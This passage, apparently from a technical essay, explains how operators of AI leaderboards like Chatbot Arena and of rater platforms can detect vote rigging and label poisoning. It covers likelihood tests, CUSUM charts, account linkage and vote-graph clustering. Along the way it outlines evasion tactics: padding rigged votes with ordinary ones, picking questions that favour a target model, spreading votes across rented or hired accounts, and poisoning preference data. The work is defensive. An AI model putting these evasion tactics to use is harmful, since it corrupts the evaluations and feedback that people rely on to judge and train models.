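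*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* applies the same likelihood test to its own attacks. The test worked against one of the two methods in which the attacker votes in every comparison. When the attacker cast about 20 percent of their votes as an ordinary voter would, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the attack lost less than 15 percent of its effect on the ranking. The other method was hard to detect even without these ordinary votes.

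Both tests measure how unusual an account's votes are, while *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests looking at which model the votes help. An honest person's votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects on any one model's rank, so an account whose votes always improve the same model's position is suspicious. Bradley-Terry arithmetic supports this idea. A win raises a model's score and a loss lowers it, in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If a model should win 60 percent of its comparisons, each win adds 0.4 units and each loss subtracts 0.6. An honest voter's effect averages out to zero, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. Someone who always votes for the model adds 0.4 units each time, so the sum keeps growing, even though the model is a favorite and each vote looks normal.

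The same sum can include votes between other models, to catch attacks that use every comparison. If an honest vote helps any given model half the time, the chance that 20 honest votes in a row all help one particular model is about one in a million. The operator does not know the target, so it has to check every model. With 129 models, the chance of falsely flagging an honest account rises to at most about one in 8,000. *Leaderboard Hacking* notes that the manipulation would still be hard to detect if the attacker spread it over a group of users or distorted only some votes.

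The paper also describes an attack that leaves no trace in the votes. The attacker asks questions that suit the target, such as coding questions for a model that is good at code, and then votes honestly. Each vote agrees with what other people would say about the same answers, but the mix of questions favors one model. Only a test of the questions could detect this, and it might well be unable to distinguish the attacker from a professional programmer.

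### How much one vote can prove

None of these tests can do better than the evidence in the votes allows, and a simple example shows how little there is. Suppose that honest voters prefer the target in 60 percent of comparisons and a manipulator votes for it in 95 percent. A vote for the target is then 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, times as likely from the manipulator as from an honest voter. A vote against it is only 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, times as likely. To combine votes, one multiplies these likelihood ratios or, more conveniently, adds their natural logarithms. The unit of evidence on that scale is the nat. A manipulator's vote provides on average

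0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.33 nats

Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats, so the operator needs about 21 votes on the target, before allowing for how rare manipulators are. If the target appears in 1 percent of comparisons and the account votes normally in the rest, those 21 votes take about 2,100 comparisons, or six weeks at 50 comparisons a day.

The number depends heavily on how good the target is:

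| Honest votes for the target | Nats per vote | Votes needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.96 | 8 | 800 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 74 | 7,400 |

A restrained manipulator is also harder to catch. Voting for the target 75 percent of the time, when honest voters would do so 60 percent of the time, reduces the effect of each vote by a little over half but cuts the evidence by 85 percent. The operator would then need about 140 votes on the target to detect the manipulation.

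Hardly any account votes that often. The roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues analyzed came from about 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each. If an account casts five votes on the target, the manipulator is ten times as likely as an honest voter to favor it every time, but 8 percent of honest voters would do the same. On a site with hundreds of thousands of accounts, five such votes are not enough to identify a manipulator. Limits on votes per account make an attack more expensive by requiring more accounts, but they also leave less evidence against each one. The operator can combine the evidence from many small accounts if it can show that one person controls them.

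The operator can update the likelihood ratio after every vote instead of waiting for one of five scheduled checks. However often anybody looks, the chance that an honest account ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Chiang and colleagues tried related methods that allow continuous checking, but the versions they tried had too little power to detect anomalous users. The guarantee holds only if the baseline fits the person. A sincere fan who picks the target 95 percent of the time because they like its style produces the same evidence as the manipulator.

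Training labels usually come without a record of how other people voted on the same pair of answers. An operator could instead use a reward model's prediction as the baseline, provided the model was trained without labels from the account under examination. Otherwise, a manipulator who submitted many labels would influence the baseline used to judge them. The prediction would be less precise than a baseline drawn from thousands of votes on the same two models, particularly on obscure subjects, where poisoning seems to need the fewest labels.

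### Comparisons without a vote

A manipulator who votes only when the target appears leaves many comparisons without votes, much as a spoofer leaves many cancelled orders. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, the attacker needed 557 votes over 35,000 interactions to push the top model down to second place, and so abstained more than 98 percent of the time.

A high abstention rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because many visitors come to Arena for free access to AI models and never vote. The site's conversations far outnumber its votes, although many of those conversations were not comparisons.

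The comparisons in which the account did vote are more revealing. Suppose an account has cast five votes, all in comparisons that included the same model. If the site has 129 models and shows them equally often, an account that votes without regard to the models has about a one in nine million chance of doing this. The five votes are close to conclusive evidence because the account skipped comparisons without that model. Five votes for the target from an account that also votes on everything else would be worthless as evidence.

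Real cases would be less clear, because the attacker sometimes mistakes another model for the target. If that happens in 5 percent of the comparisons without the target, the target would appear in only about 23 percent of the account's votes, which is still 15 times the normal share. Honest people can also vote on the same model several times in a row by chance. If a site shows a new model in a fifth of all comparisons, an honest person whose first vote involved that model has about a one in 600 chance that their next four votes will too.

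*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tests a rule that ignores a user's next 200 votes after the user abstains many times in a row. Even with the threshold set at 100 abstentions, the rule removed 80 percent of the gain for an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Such an attacker often abstains that many times, because with 129 models, about a fifth of the waits for the target last at least 100 comparisons. *Leaderboard Hacking* similarly recommends that leaderboards stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting. A strict limit would bother honest visitors who only want to read the answers, and might lead them to vote at random just to continue.

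The trail disappears if the attacker votes in every comparison, whether to help the target indirectly or only to fill the gaps. The trail is also of little use outside comparison sites. Paid raters normally have to judge every item, while a customer who uses a chatbot at work may rate one answer in a hundred, mostly because that answer was unusually good or bad. Comparison sites can at least record skips. In one mode, Arena lets users skip a vote and leaves the skips out of the ranking, but it could still store them for surveillance.

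### Watching all votes on one model

If a manipulator spreads votes over hundreds of accounts, the total may look abnormal even though each account looks normal. Suppose honest visitors cast 400 votes a day in comparisons that include the target, and the target wins 60 percent of them. If a manipulator adds 30 wins a day, the target's share of wins rises to 62.8 percent. Its rating would rise by about 20 points on the chess-style scale if only these votes counted.

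After one day, the target has about 270 wins in 430 votes, when 258 would be normal. The excess of 12 is only 1.2 standard deviations. After ten days, the target has about 2,700 wins in 4,300 votes, an excess of 120 over the expected 2,580. The standard deviation is

√(4,300 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 32

so the excess is about 3.7 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 10,000 tries. The manipulator cast 300 votes, but 180 of them would have been wins anyway if honest people had cast them, so only 120 show up as an excess.

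In practice, a model's opponents change from day to day, so the operator would calculate its expected number of wins by adding up its Bradley-Terry win probabilities for the comparisons actually shown. Counting votes without looking at who won would work less well, because thirty extra votes on top of 400 would be hard to distinguish from the usual differences between weekdays and weekends.

The operator also does not know when an attack began. A ten-day window that includes only three days of the attack dilutes the signal, while a one-day window is too short. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose. For each day t, the operator expresses the excess of wins in standard deviations, z_t, and updates a running total:

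S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. It pulls the total back toward zero on ordinary days. The total can't go below zero, so low values from a long quiet period can't offset high values during a later attack. With k = 0.5, a day at 1.4 raises the total from 0 to 0.9. A day at 0.2 then lowers it to 0.6, and a day at −1.5 returns it to 0. The chart raises an alert when the total S exceeds a limit h. A second chart with the signs reversed monitors for attempts to push a model down.

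In the example, the planted wins add about 1.2 standard deviations a day, so the total climbs by about 0.7 a day after the allowance is subtracted. With h = 5, the alert comes after about eight days on average. A model with only honest votes triggers a false alert about once in 940 days, so a site that watches 129 models would get about one a week. Raising h to 8 delays the alert to about 12 days and reduces false alerts across the whole site to one in about five months. Twelve days may be too slow if the manipulator cares only about the ranking on the day a bet pays out, so an operator might lower h just before such a date and accept more false alerts.

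These figures assume that votes are independent and that honest voters keep preferring the target 60 percent of the time. Neither is quite true.

### When honest voters change

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that did not change during that time. Arena lets a visitor choose one of the answers, call a tie or say that both are bad. Within the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

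The increase in "both are bad" votes appeared among people who kept voting from the same address, and later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. Harder questions and changes to the site or in answer length did not explain it. It probably happened because people got used to better models and expected more. A CUSUM chart of "both are bad" votes, with its baseline fixed at the start and 400 votes a day, would have raised an alert within about five weeks. The alert would have reflected a real change in voting, though no one was manipulating the votes.

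Choices between two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The 95 percent confidence interval for its total change over more than seven months runs from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points, less than the 2.8 points that the manipulator added in the example. This is a good reason to base alerts on wins and losses rather than on verdicts about whether an answer is good enough. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are such verdicts, so the result is less reassuring for them. The average could also hide shifts in opposite directions for particular pairs, and the stronger model's share did fall during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

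An operator can correct for changes that affect all models. Chen and colleagues found a significant rise in "both are bad" votes for 17 of 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they then estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change. The average increase dropped from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though four of the 18 models still had a significant trend up or down. An operator who keeps some old, unchanged models on the site could use them in the same way to estimate how much of a shift is common to all models.

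Votes in the same week also tend to move together, perhaps because of news or a temporary change to the site. Allowing for this more than doubled the margin of error of the researchers' main estimate. The simple formula for the standard deviation may therefore make an ordinary bad week look like an attack. It is safer to base the limit on how much a model's results have varied from day to day.

Launches cause sudden changes in voting just when a new model's rating is easiest to move. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena normally received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day but saw spikes when it added models or updated the ranking. In the later data, the share of "both are bad" votes rose 5.0 points when one version of GPT-4o arrived and fell 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did. On August 7, 2024, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 comparisons a day, and the share of "both are bad"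 votes jumped. At such times, curious members of the public, fans of the company that launched the model, and purchased accounts can each produce a surge of first-time voters who favor one model.

The questions users ask also change. After Google's image model "nano-banana" became popular in August 2025, so many people came to Arena for pictures that some asked for them in a section that could not produce any. Arena filtered out those comparisons. In September 2025 it also began marking some scores as preliminary. A model that took part anonymously before its launch keeps the mark until it has collected enough votes cast after the launch. Readers, including people who bet on the ranking, can see from the mark that the score may still change, though it doesn't identify any manipulators.

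Changes to the voting site can shift results in ways that resemble manipulation. A new interface in May 2025 let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that could see the earlier winning answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, which made up about 30 percent of votes, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. On a chart of wins and losses, this could have looked like a campaign against Google and in favor of Anthropic. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so the cause was at least partly technical.

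The problem came up again in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both effects in its ranking formula. An anomaly test would need the same corrections, or a separate baseline for each source of votes. A dated list of changes to the site would also help, because analysts could check it before suspecting anyone.

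Recalculating the baseline every month from recent votes would stop slow changes in taste from causing alerts, but it would also hide a slow attack. If the manipulator in the example kept adding 30 wins a day, the baseline would rise to 62.8 percent after a month, and the chart would no longer show the excess. A fixed baseline would preserve the evidence of an attack, but honest changes would still cause false alerts. Old reference models help with changes that affect everyone, so the operator could use them to correct a fixed baseline and investigate any remaining excess.

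The end of an attack may be easier to detect than its beginning. When the manipulator stops, the target's daily share of wins falls from 62.8 percent back to 60 percent, although its leaderboard rating may never fall back. If the drop comes the day after a betting contract pays out, and neither the site nor the model has changed, it resembles the next-morning reversal that exposes manipulation of closing prices. By then the operator is too late to prevent the payout, but can still remove the votes and look for the accounts that cast them.

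## Linking accounts that share a controller

Five votes on the target are weak evidence about a single account. At 0.33 nats per vote, as in the earlier example, they give about 1.7 nats, or odds of 5 to 1. Fifty such accounts together give about 83 nats, or odds of roughly 10³⁶ to 1, so if one person controls them all, that person almost certainly favors the target.

The operator must have a reason other than the votes for grouping those fifty accounts. Among a million honest accounts with five votes each on the target, about 78,000 would favor it every time. Any fifty of these would give 115 nats without any coordination. Searching for groups in the votes alone therefore requires different statistics. In account linkage, the operator first groups accounts using other evidence, such as a shared device or payout account, and then examines their votes.

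### Who is behind an account

Financial firms have to know their customers, so a broker checks a person's identity documents and tax number before opening an account. A company that trades usually needs a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code in a public register that also lists parent companies. Brokers commonly ask companies to name anyone who owns at least 25 percent. In the EU, firms that report trades to regulators also identify the person who decided to trade, who may not be the account's owner. When these records leave doubt about who controls an account, investigators compare addresses and phone numbers and trace the bank transfers that funded each account.

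Feedback operators have less identifying information to work with, and the amount depends on the channel. Paid raters provide the most. According to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, people who sign up to train AI models give their name, address, phone number, and identity and tax information, and set up a payment method, usually PayPal. The payout account is the closest equivalent to a market's funding trail because someone has to receive the wages.

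A company that collects ratings inside its own product has logins and device data, plus payment card details if the customer subscribes. A comparison site that lets people vote without an account may have only an IP address and some browser details, so someone who changes networks and clears their browser data can look like a new visitor.

### Adding up shared features

Two accounts with the same controller more often share several features that suggest common control than one that proves it, so the operator has to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Statisticians have a similar problem when they combine census or hospital records that lack a common identification number. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard solution, probabilistic record linkage, in 1969.

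Their method compares two frequencies for each feature. Let m be the share of pairs with the same controller that have the feature in common, and u the share of pairs with different controllers that have it in common by chance. A shared feature adds

ln(m / u)

to the evidence for a link, and a feature that differs adds

ln((1 − m) / (1 − u))

which is normally negative. The sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, as *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains, so it is in nats like the evidence from votes. The following figures are invented, for a platform whose raters write their own prompts:

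| Feature | Same controller (m) | Different controllers (u) | Nats if shared | Nats if not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Range of internet addresses | 60% | 0.05% | +7.1 | −0.9 |
| Payout account | 30% | 0.0001% | +12.6 | −0.4 |
| Login times | 50% | 1% | +3.9 | −0.7 |
| Unusual prompt wording | 40% | 0.1% | +6.0 | −0.5 |

The sum must be large to show that two accounts probably share a controller, because nearly all pairs don't. Suppose the platform has a million accounts, and 40 manipulators control 50 each. Each group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, so 49,000 pairs share a controller, out of about 500 billion. That is about one pair in ten million, so a sum of 16.1 nats only brings a pair to even odds.

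Two accounts that share all four features have 29.6 nats of evidence for a link, which leaves odds of about 700,000 to 1 in its favor. If a more careful manipulator uses a separate payout account for each identity, the evidence falls to 16.6 nats and the odds to about 1.6 to 1.

Fellegi and Sunter would send this second pair to a human reviewer. Their method links pairs that score above an upper threshold, treats pairs below a lower one as non-links, and leaves the rest for a person to examine. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) notes that Fellegi and Sunter proved this rule sends as few pairs as possible to review for given error rates. The proof does not determine where to put the thresholds. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls that choice subjective and says that people often make it after checking pairs by hand.

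The thresholds also depend on which features are available. Voters without a payout account need their own thresholds because their scores can never reach the 29.6 nats of the first pair.

Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent both among pairs with the same controller and among pairs with different controllers. In practice, features are often correlated. Two colleagues in one office share a range of addresses and probably log in at similar hours. If 30 percent of unrelated pairs on the same range also have matching login times, compared with 1 percent of unrelated pairs in general, the login times add only 0.5 nats instead of 3.9. For the pair with separate payout accounts, the odds then drop from 1.6 to 1 in favor of a link to about 18 to 1 against it. Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for such correlations, but the operator has to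 know that they exist.

The frequency u is easier to estimate than m. An operator can estimate u by comparing random pairs of accounts, since almost none of them have the same controller. To estimate m, it needs pairs known to be linked, and most of those will come from groups it has already caught. Those groups were probably careless, so estimates of m will exaggerate how often manipulators reuse an address or a payout account.

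### Five hundred billion pairs

Even a tiny rate of chance matches causes trouble at this scale. A million accounts form

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million crosses the threshold by chance, the operator gets 500,000 false links. In the example, fewer than one link in ten would be correct, even if the method found all 49,000 real ones.

False links can also combine to put unrelated accounts in the same group, if matching A to B and B to C is enough to group all three. With 500,000 false links, each account has one on average. If the links fell at random, small groups would begin to merge into very large ones at this point. With twice as many, about 80 percent of all accounts would end up in a single group.

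The classic method avoids such chains by judging each pair separately, but its results can contradict each other. It may link A to B and B to C but reject a link between A and C, even though the first two links imply the third. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that the results for some pairs often determine the result for another, so the assumption that pairs are independent does not strictly hold.

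Honest accounts in a cluster can also hide the manipulator. On average, five votes from one of the manipulator's accounts add 1.7 nats of evidence against the cluster, while five from an honest account subtract 2.8. If more than about 37 percent of the cluster's members are honest, the total is likely to be negative, and a test that treats the cluster as one voter would clear everybody in it. An operator could use a test that allows for some honest members, but that test would need more votes to reach the same certainty.

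The usual remedy is blocking, which means comparing only accounts that already have something in common. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020), this saves computing time and makes the links more accurate. If a million accounts fall into 10,000 address ranges of 100 accounts each, only about 50 million pairs remain. A chance match rate of one in a million would yield about 50 false links. The rate may well be higher within a block, because people on the same network resemble each other in other ways. Blocking by address also misses a manipulator who gives every account a different address, so an operator would need to repeat the search, blocking by other features.

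### Two systems at Facebook

The best measurements of linkage in practice come from social media, where fake accounts have long been a problem. Researchers call them Sybil accounts, which *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) defines as fake identities that unfairly increase one malicious user's power or resources. Facebook has tested two systems on a very large scale. Both rely mainly on the fact that a person who runs many accounts tends to use them for the same things at the same times.

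The first system, *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), looks for groups of accounts that "like" the same Facebook Pages around the same time. It defines suspicious behavior by the number of accounts, the number of Pages they all like, and how close together in time the likes for each Page are. With the paper's example settings, it searches for at least 20 accounts that like the same five Pages, with all the likes for any one Page falling within a week. Facebook keeps its real settings secret. A slightly looser version also catches accounts that skip a few of the Pages.

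These settings severely limit someone who sells likes. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could otherwise deliver 100,000 likes at once. Under the example rule, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, but the other 96 can get only 19 likes each at a time, for a total of 5,824. After that, each of those 96 Pages can gain at most 19 likes a week.

Facebook staff checked 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch had found in February 2013. They concluded that all 22 came from deception, though a sample this small is consistent with a precision as low as 87 percent. Only five of the clusters consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, which used real people's accounts to like Pages without the owners' knowledge. The researchers also planted attacks in an artificial network with 410 million connections. One run of the program flagged no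 innocent accounts and found nearly all the attackers in large attacks, but it often missed attacks that only just met the definition.

CopyCatch would work poorly on a leaderboard. Facebook's attackers used the same accounts for many customers, so those accounts liked many of the same Pages. A manipulator who wants to raise one model's rank has only one target, so a rule that requires five common targets would never catch them. A vendor whose raters label many subjects would have the same problem with a campaign that focused on one subject.

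SynchroTrap, the later system, can also link accounts that repeat an action, such as logging in from the same address. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe how it works:

1. It treats actions from two accounts as a match if they involve the same internet address, or the same target, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
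2. For each pair of accounts, it divides the number of matches by the total number of different actions, counting each match once. If one account logs in ten times and another eight times, with six matches, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5.
3. It links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and puts all accounts that are connected through such links into one cluster.
4. It discards small clusters, because Facebook's security team had found that nearly all the accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious.

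The first step also serves as blocking, since the system never compares accounts that share no address or target. Facebook applied SynchroTrap separately to logins, photo uploads, app installations, Page likes and Instagram follows. In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed between 99 and 100 percent of the accounts in each category. In the three categories where Facebook already had other detectors, at least three quarters of the accounts SynchroTrap found were new.

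Cao and colleagues do not report how many malicious accounts the system missed. The system's high precision depends partly on ignoring small groups, and a threshold of 200 would also have ignored the fifty accounts in the example. A group of fifty had little influence on Facebook, which had 600 million daily users at the time, but it can matter much more where a few hundred votes or labels are enough to change the outcome. Lowering the threshold would find more of these accounts but would probably reduce precision.

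The researchers also derive an upper limit on how many accounts an attacker can use on one target without detection. In their example, with a one-week period and one-hour matches, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts. In practice, an attacker can evade the system by spreading actions over enough hours or addresses, although this takes more time and money.

For a comparison site, a shared IP address is probably a better basis for matching accounts than a shared target. Hundreds of honest people may vote on a popular model within the same hour, and the site decides when each of them sees it. Matching by address is also limited because attackers can use many addresses. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap found had used about 1.2 million.

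### Honest accounts that look linked

Many honest people share an IP address, because offices and universities often connect everyone through a few addresses, and mobile networks can put thousands of phones behind one. Cao and colleagues found that most IP addresses used to log in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, while a few had more than 100,000.

An operator can allow for this by giving more weight to rare addresses. Suppose a controller uses the same address for two accounts 60 percent of the time, as in the table. If a fraction f of all accounts use a particular address, sharing it is worth about

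ln(0.6 / f)

If two accounts share an IP address that only five of a million accounts use, the match adds 11.7 nats of evidence that they have the same controller. If 20,000 accounts use the address, the match adds only 3.4 nats, less than matching login times do. Sharing an address is therefore weak evidence even against a manipulator who works from a large campus or a busy mobile network, because so many other people there share it too.

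Labelling agencies are a harder case because their employees may work in one building, start their shifts together, adapt prompts from the same template and be paid through the agency's payout account. They would match on all four features in the table and reach 29.6 nats, even if each person decides independently which answer is better. A vendor can have agencies register their staff and addresses in advance. It should still check whether the registered accounts vote alike on particular subjects, because an agency manager could tell the whole staff how to vote.

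AlgorithmWatch notes that family members sometimes take turns on a single account, so its typing style and working hours may change for innocent reasons.

### Rented accounts and hired strangers

Identity records show who opened an account, but somebody else may be doing the work. AlgorithmWatch found Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people traded accounts at Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, and at CrowdGen, Prolific and other platforms. The trade exists because pay varies by country. A person in Kenya can earn far more through an account in Spain or Canada, and shares the money with the account holder. When the reporters posed as an account holder offering 40 percent of the earnings, six people in Kenya discussed doing the work. One of them said the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50 percent.

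The size of this market is unclear. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarizes reporting by Business Insider, says that at least 100 Facebook groups offer such accounts and that about 40 have been removed for breaking the rules. Many offers are scams. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an Outlier account they never received. Fortune (2025) reported a similar trade in accounts for Uber drivers and DoorDash couriers, so the problem isn't specific to AI training.

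These people want wages, and nothing suggests that any of them tried to influence a model. But the same market could supply accounts to someone who wanted to. One man told the reporters that he managed a team of raters in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, though nobody has confirmed this. Only 70 annotators labelled the full dataset behind Wu and colleagues' poisoning experiment, so 40 accounts would be a majority on a project of that size.

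A rented account passes the identity check because the documents belong to a real person, as they do with a nominee account in the stock market. Fifty rented accounts can have fifty different names, tax numbers and payout accounts, so the remaining links between them are mostly behavioral, such as a shared device, similar working hours or the same typing rhythm. The man with the 40 blocked accounts did not know what had given him away, but he was sure it wasn't the service he used to hide his location. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and also uses "real-time behavioral signals". It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was doing the work.

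Behavioral links also disappear if a manipulator pays fifty strangers to vote from their own accounts at home. The manipulator still controls all fifty accounts, but they share none of the features in the table, so the table's weights would lower the odds of a link by a factor of 12. An operator might learn of the scheme from a recruitment post or a participant who complains about not getting paid. Otherwise, only the votes could connect the accounts.

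### The privacy cost

Collecting more data about raters would make linkage more accurate, but the raters may object. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb calls the company's identity checks invasive and says its tracking of workers breaks European data protection law.

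The complaints allege that Outlier placed advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, made them repeat face checks through the verification company Persona, and did not answer their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters report that up to 19 trackers followed workers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. Researchers found they could turn the recording into a video of a whole work session. Scale AI says the claims are unfounded and that Outlier discloses its practices and asks for consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

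Repeated face checks and typing records could do more to catch manipulators than advertising trackers. A face check during work can reveal that someone other than the account holder is at the keyboard, and typing patterns were the best test for AI agents in Zhang and colleagues' survey. A ruling against face checks and typing records would make rented accounts harder to find. A ban on advertising trackers would not hinder a surveillance team, because linking accounts does not require telling LinkedIn or Facebook which task somebody is working on.

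An operator can reduce the intrusion by storing codes in place of the identifiers. It calculates each code from an identifier, such as a phone number or payout account, and a secret key. The same identifier and key always give the same code, so matches remain visible, and two vendors with the same key can discover a shared payout account without exchanging bank details. The Consolidated Audit Trail also uses codes to follow customers across brokers. Without a secret key, anyone who obtained the codes for IPv4 addresses could recover the originals by calculating the code for every possible address, since there are only about 4.3 billion.

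Codes reveal only exact matches. To find accounts on the same range of addresses, the operator needs a separate code for the range. The operator also has to decide how long to keep the codes. If it deletes them after three months, a manipulator who waits four months can reuse the same payout account without a visible link to the old campaign.

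## Finding groups of accounts that vote together

If a manipulator pays fifty strangers to vote from home, their accounts are linked only by how and when they vote. Regulators, shopping sites and social networks use broadly similar methods to search for such groups. These methods work well on large groups that act together many times, but a group with one target and a few votes per account is much harder to find.

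### From votes to a graph

Two careful raters often agree simply because they both pick the better answer. To remove this effect, an operator can subtract the vote it would expect from an ordinary person. If an answer has probability p of winning, the residual of a vote is

r = (v − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where v is 1 if the account voted for the answer and 0 if it voted against it. The probability can come from the Bradley-Terry ratings on a comparison site, or from a reward model. For two accounts, i and j, that judged the same n items, the operator multiplies the residuals item by item and adds up the products:

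Z = (r_i1 r_j1 + … + r_in r_jn) / √n

If the accounts vote independently, Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Agreement on an unusual verdict adds the most to the sum. Two votes for an answer that normally wins 20 percent of the time add 4, while two for an answer that normally wins 60 percent of the time add 0.67. Each disagreement subtracts 1.

The operator then draws a graph in which each point is an account and each link joins two accounts with a high Z. It searches the graph for clusters, which are groups of accounts with many links to each other and few to accounts outside the group.

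Some links and clusters appear by chance. To find out how many, the operator shuffles the votes by randomly reassigning each item's verdicts among the accounts that judged it. Each account keeps the same items and each answer keeps the same number of wins, so any remaining agreement is accidental. Suppose the operator does this 1,000 times and the shuffled graphs average 1,000 links, with a standard deviation of 35, while the real graph has 1,500. Some accounts are clearly not voting independently, but about two thirds of the links in the real graph are accidental.

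An operator can also compare which items accounts choose to vote on, but the results depend heavily on how they calculate the overlap expected by chance. Catalano and Mantegna (2026) compared four ways of doing this in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*. They found that the simplest formula goes wrong mainly because it ignores differences in popularity. Suppose two accounts each vote on 100 of 10,000 items. If all items are equally popular, the accounts share one item on average. If 100 popular items attract half of all votes, they share about 25, so an operator who ignored popularity would link almost all accounts.

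### Too few items in common

An average of one shared item is too few to show that two accounts are coordinating. Two accounts that always give the same verdict have a Z of about √n, where n is the number of items they share, so a single shared item gives a Z of only about 1. A million accounts form 500 billion pairs, and the operator would need a Z of about 7 to keep the number of accidental links near one. That takes 49 shared items, and each account would have to judge 700 of 10,000 random items to share that many on average.

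A small workforce is easier to check. Seventy raters form only 2,415 pairs, so a Z of 4 is enough. Reaching it takes 16 shared items, or 400 judgments per rater. But if a developer buys only one label per item to save money, no two raters share an item, however many they judge.

Visitors to comparison sites write their own prompts, but the same models appear repeatedly. With 129 models there are 8,256 possible pairs, so two accounts with 100 votes each have only about 1.2 pairs in common. If the operator instead calculates how much each account favors each model, the two accounts can be compared on about 80 models. However, each account's score for a model is based on only one or two votes, and manipulators who lie about one model would vote independently on the other 79.

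### Traders who deal mostly with one another

Market investigators have an extra source of evidence, because every trade connects two accounts. A common definition of a collusion set is a group of traders who trade heavily with one another compared with their trading with everyone else. Suppose five traders each account for 1 percent of a stock's volume. If counterparties were matched at random, each trader would do about 4 percent of their trading with the other four. If the real figure is 90 percent, the five are probably colluding.

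Finding the five among thousands is difficult. Sarswat, Abraham and Ghosh (2015), in *Identifying collusion groups using spectral clustering*, treat each trader in a rarely traded stock as a point in a graph. They apply spectral clustering, which uses matrix algebra to split a graph where the connections are weakest.

The largest recent study of this kind, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined 67.7 million trades on the betting site Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket's accounts are digital wallets, which anyone could open without proving their identity. The site charged no trading fees, and many users expected it to reward active traders with free tokens, so people had a reason to trade with themselves.

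The researchers' method has three steps:

1. It gives each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1: the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it sold or offset nearly everything it held.
2. It repeatedly recalculates each score as half the starting score plus half the average score of the wallet's counterparties, weighted by volume.
3. In each market, it picks the cutoff, between 0.8 and 0.99, that leaves the least trading between flagged and unflagged wallets. If this trading exceeds 10 percent at every cutoff, the method flags nobody in that market.

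A day trader who always closes positions also starts at 1. But if the trader's counterparties score 0.4 on average, the trader's score falls to 0.7 and the trader is not flagged. A member of a closed ring stays at 1 because the counterparties also score 1. If outsiders with scores of 0.4 intercept a tenth of the ring's trades, its members still score about 0.95.

The method flagged 24.2 percent of all shares traded. In 14 percent of wallets, flagged trades made up more than half of the volume. The weekly flagged share peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by the following summer and rose to about 20 percent in early October 2025. Among the large categories, sports markets had the highest flagged share, at 45 percent.

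Nobody knows the true amount of wash trading, so the researchers checked the method on groups of wallets that other evidence connected:

| What connected the wallets | Wallets | Share of internal trading flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Money transfers leading back to one wallet | 1,028 | 99.9% |
| Random ten-character names and similar trading | 43,011 | 90.9% |
| Money passed along 81 parallel chains of wallets | 1,823 | 56.0% |
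| Three-way trades around a few central wallets | 890 | 8.7% |
| One wallet trading with some 1,800 others of almost the same age | 1,816 | 0.0% |

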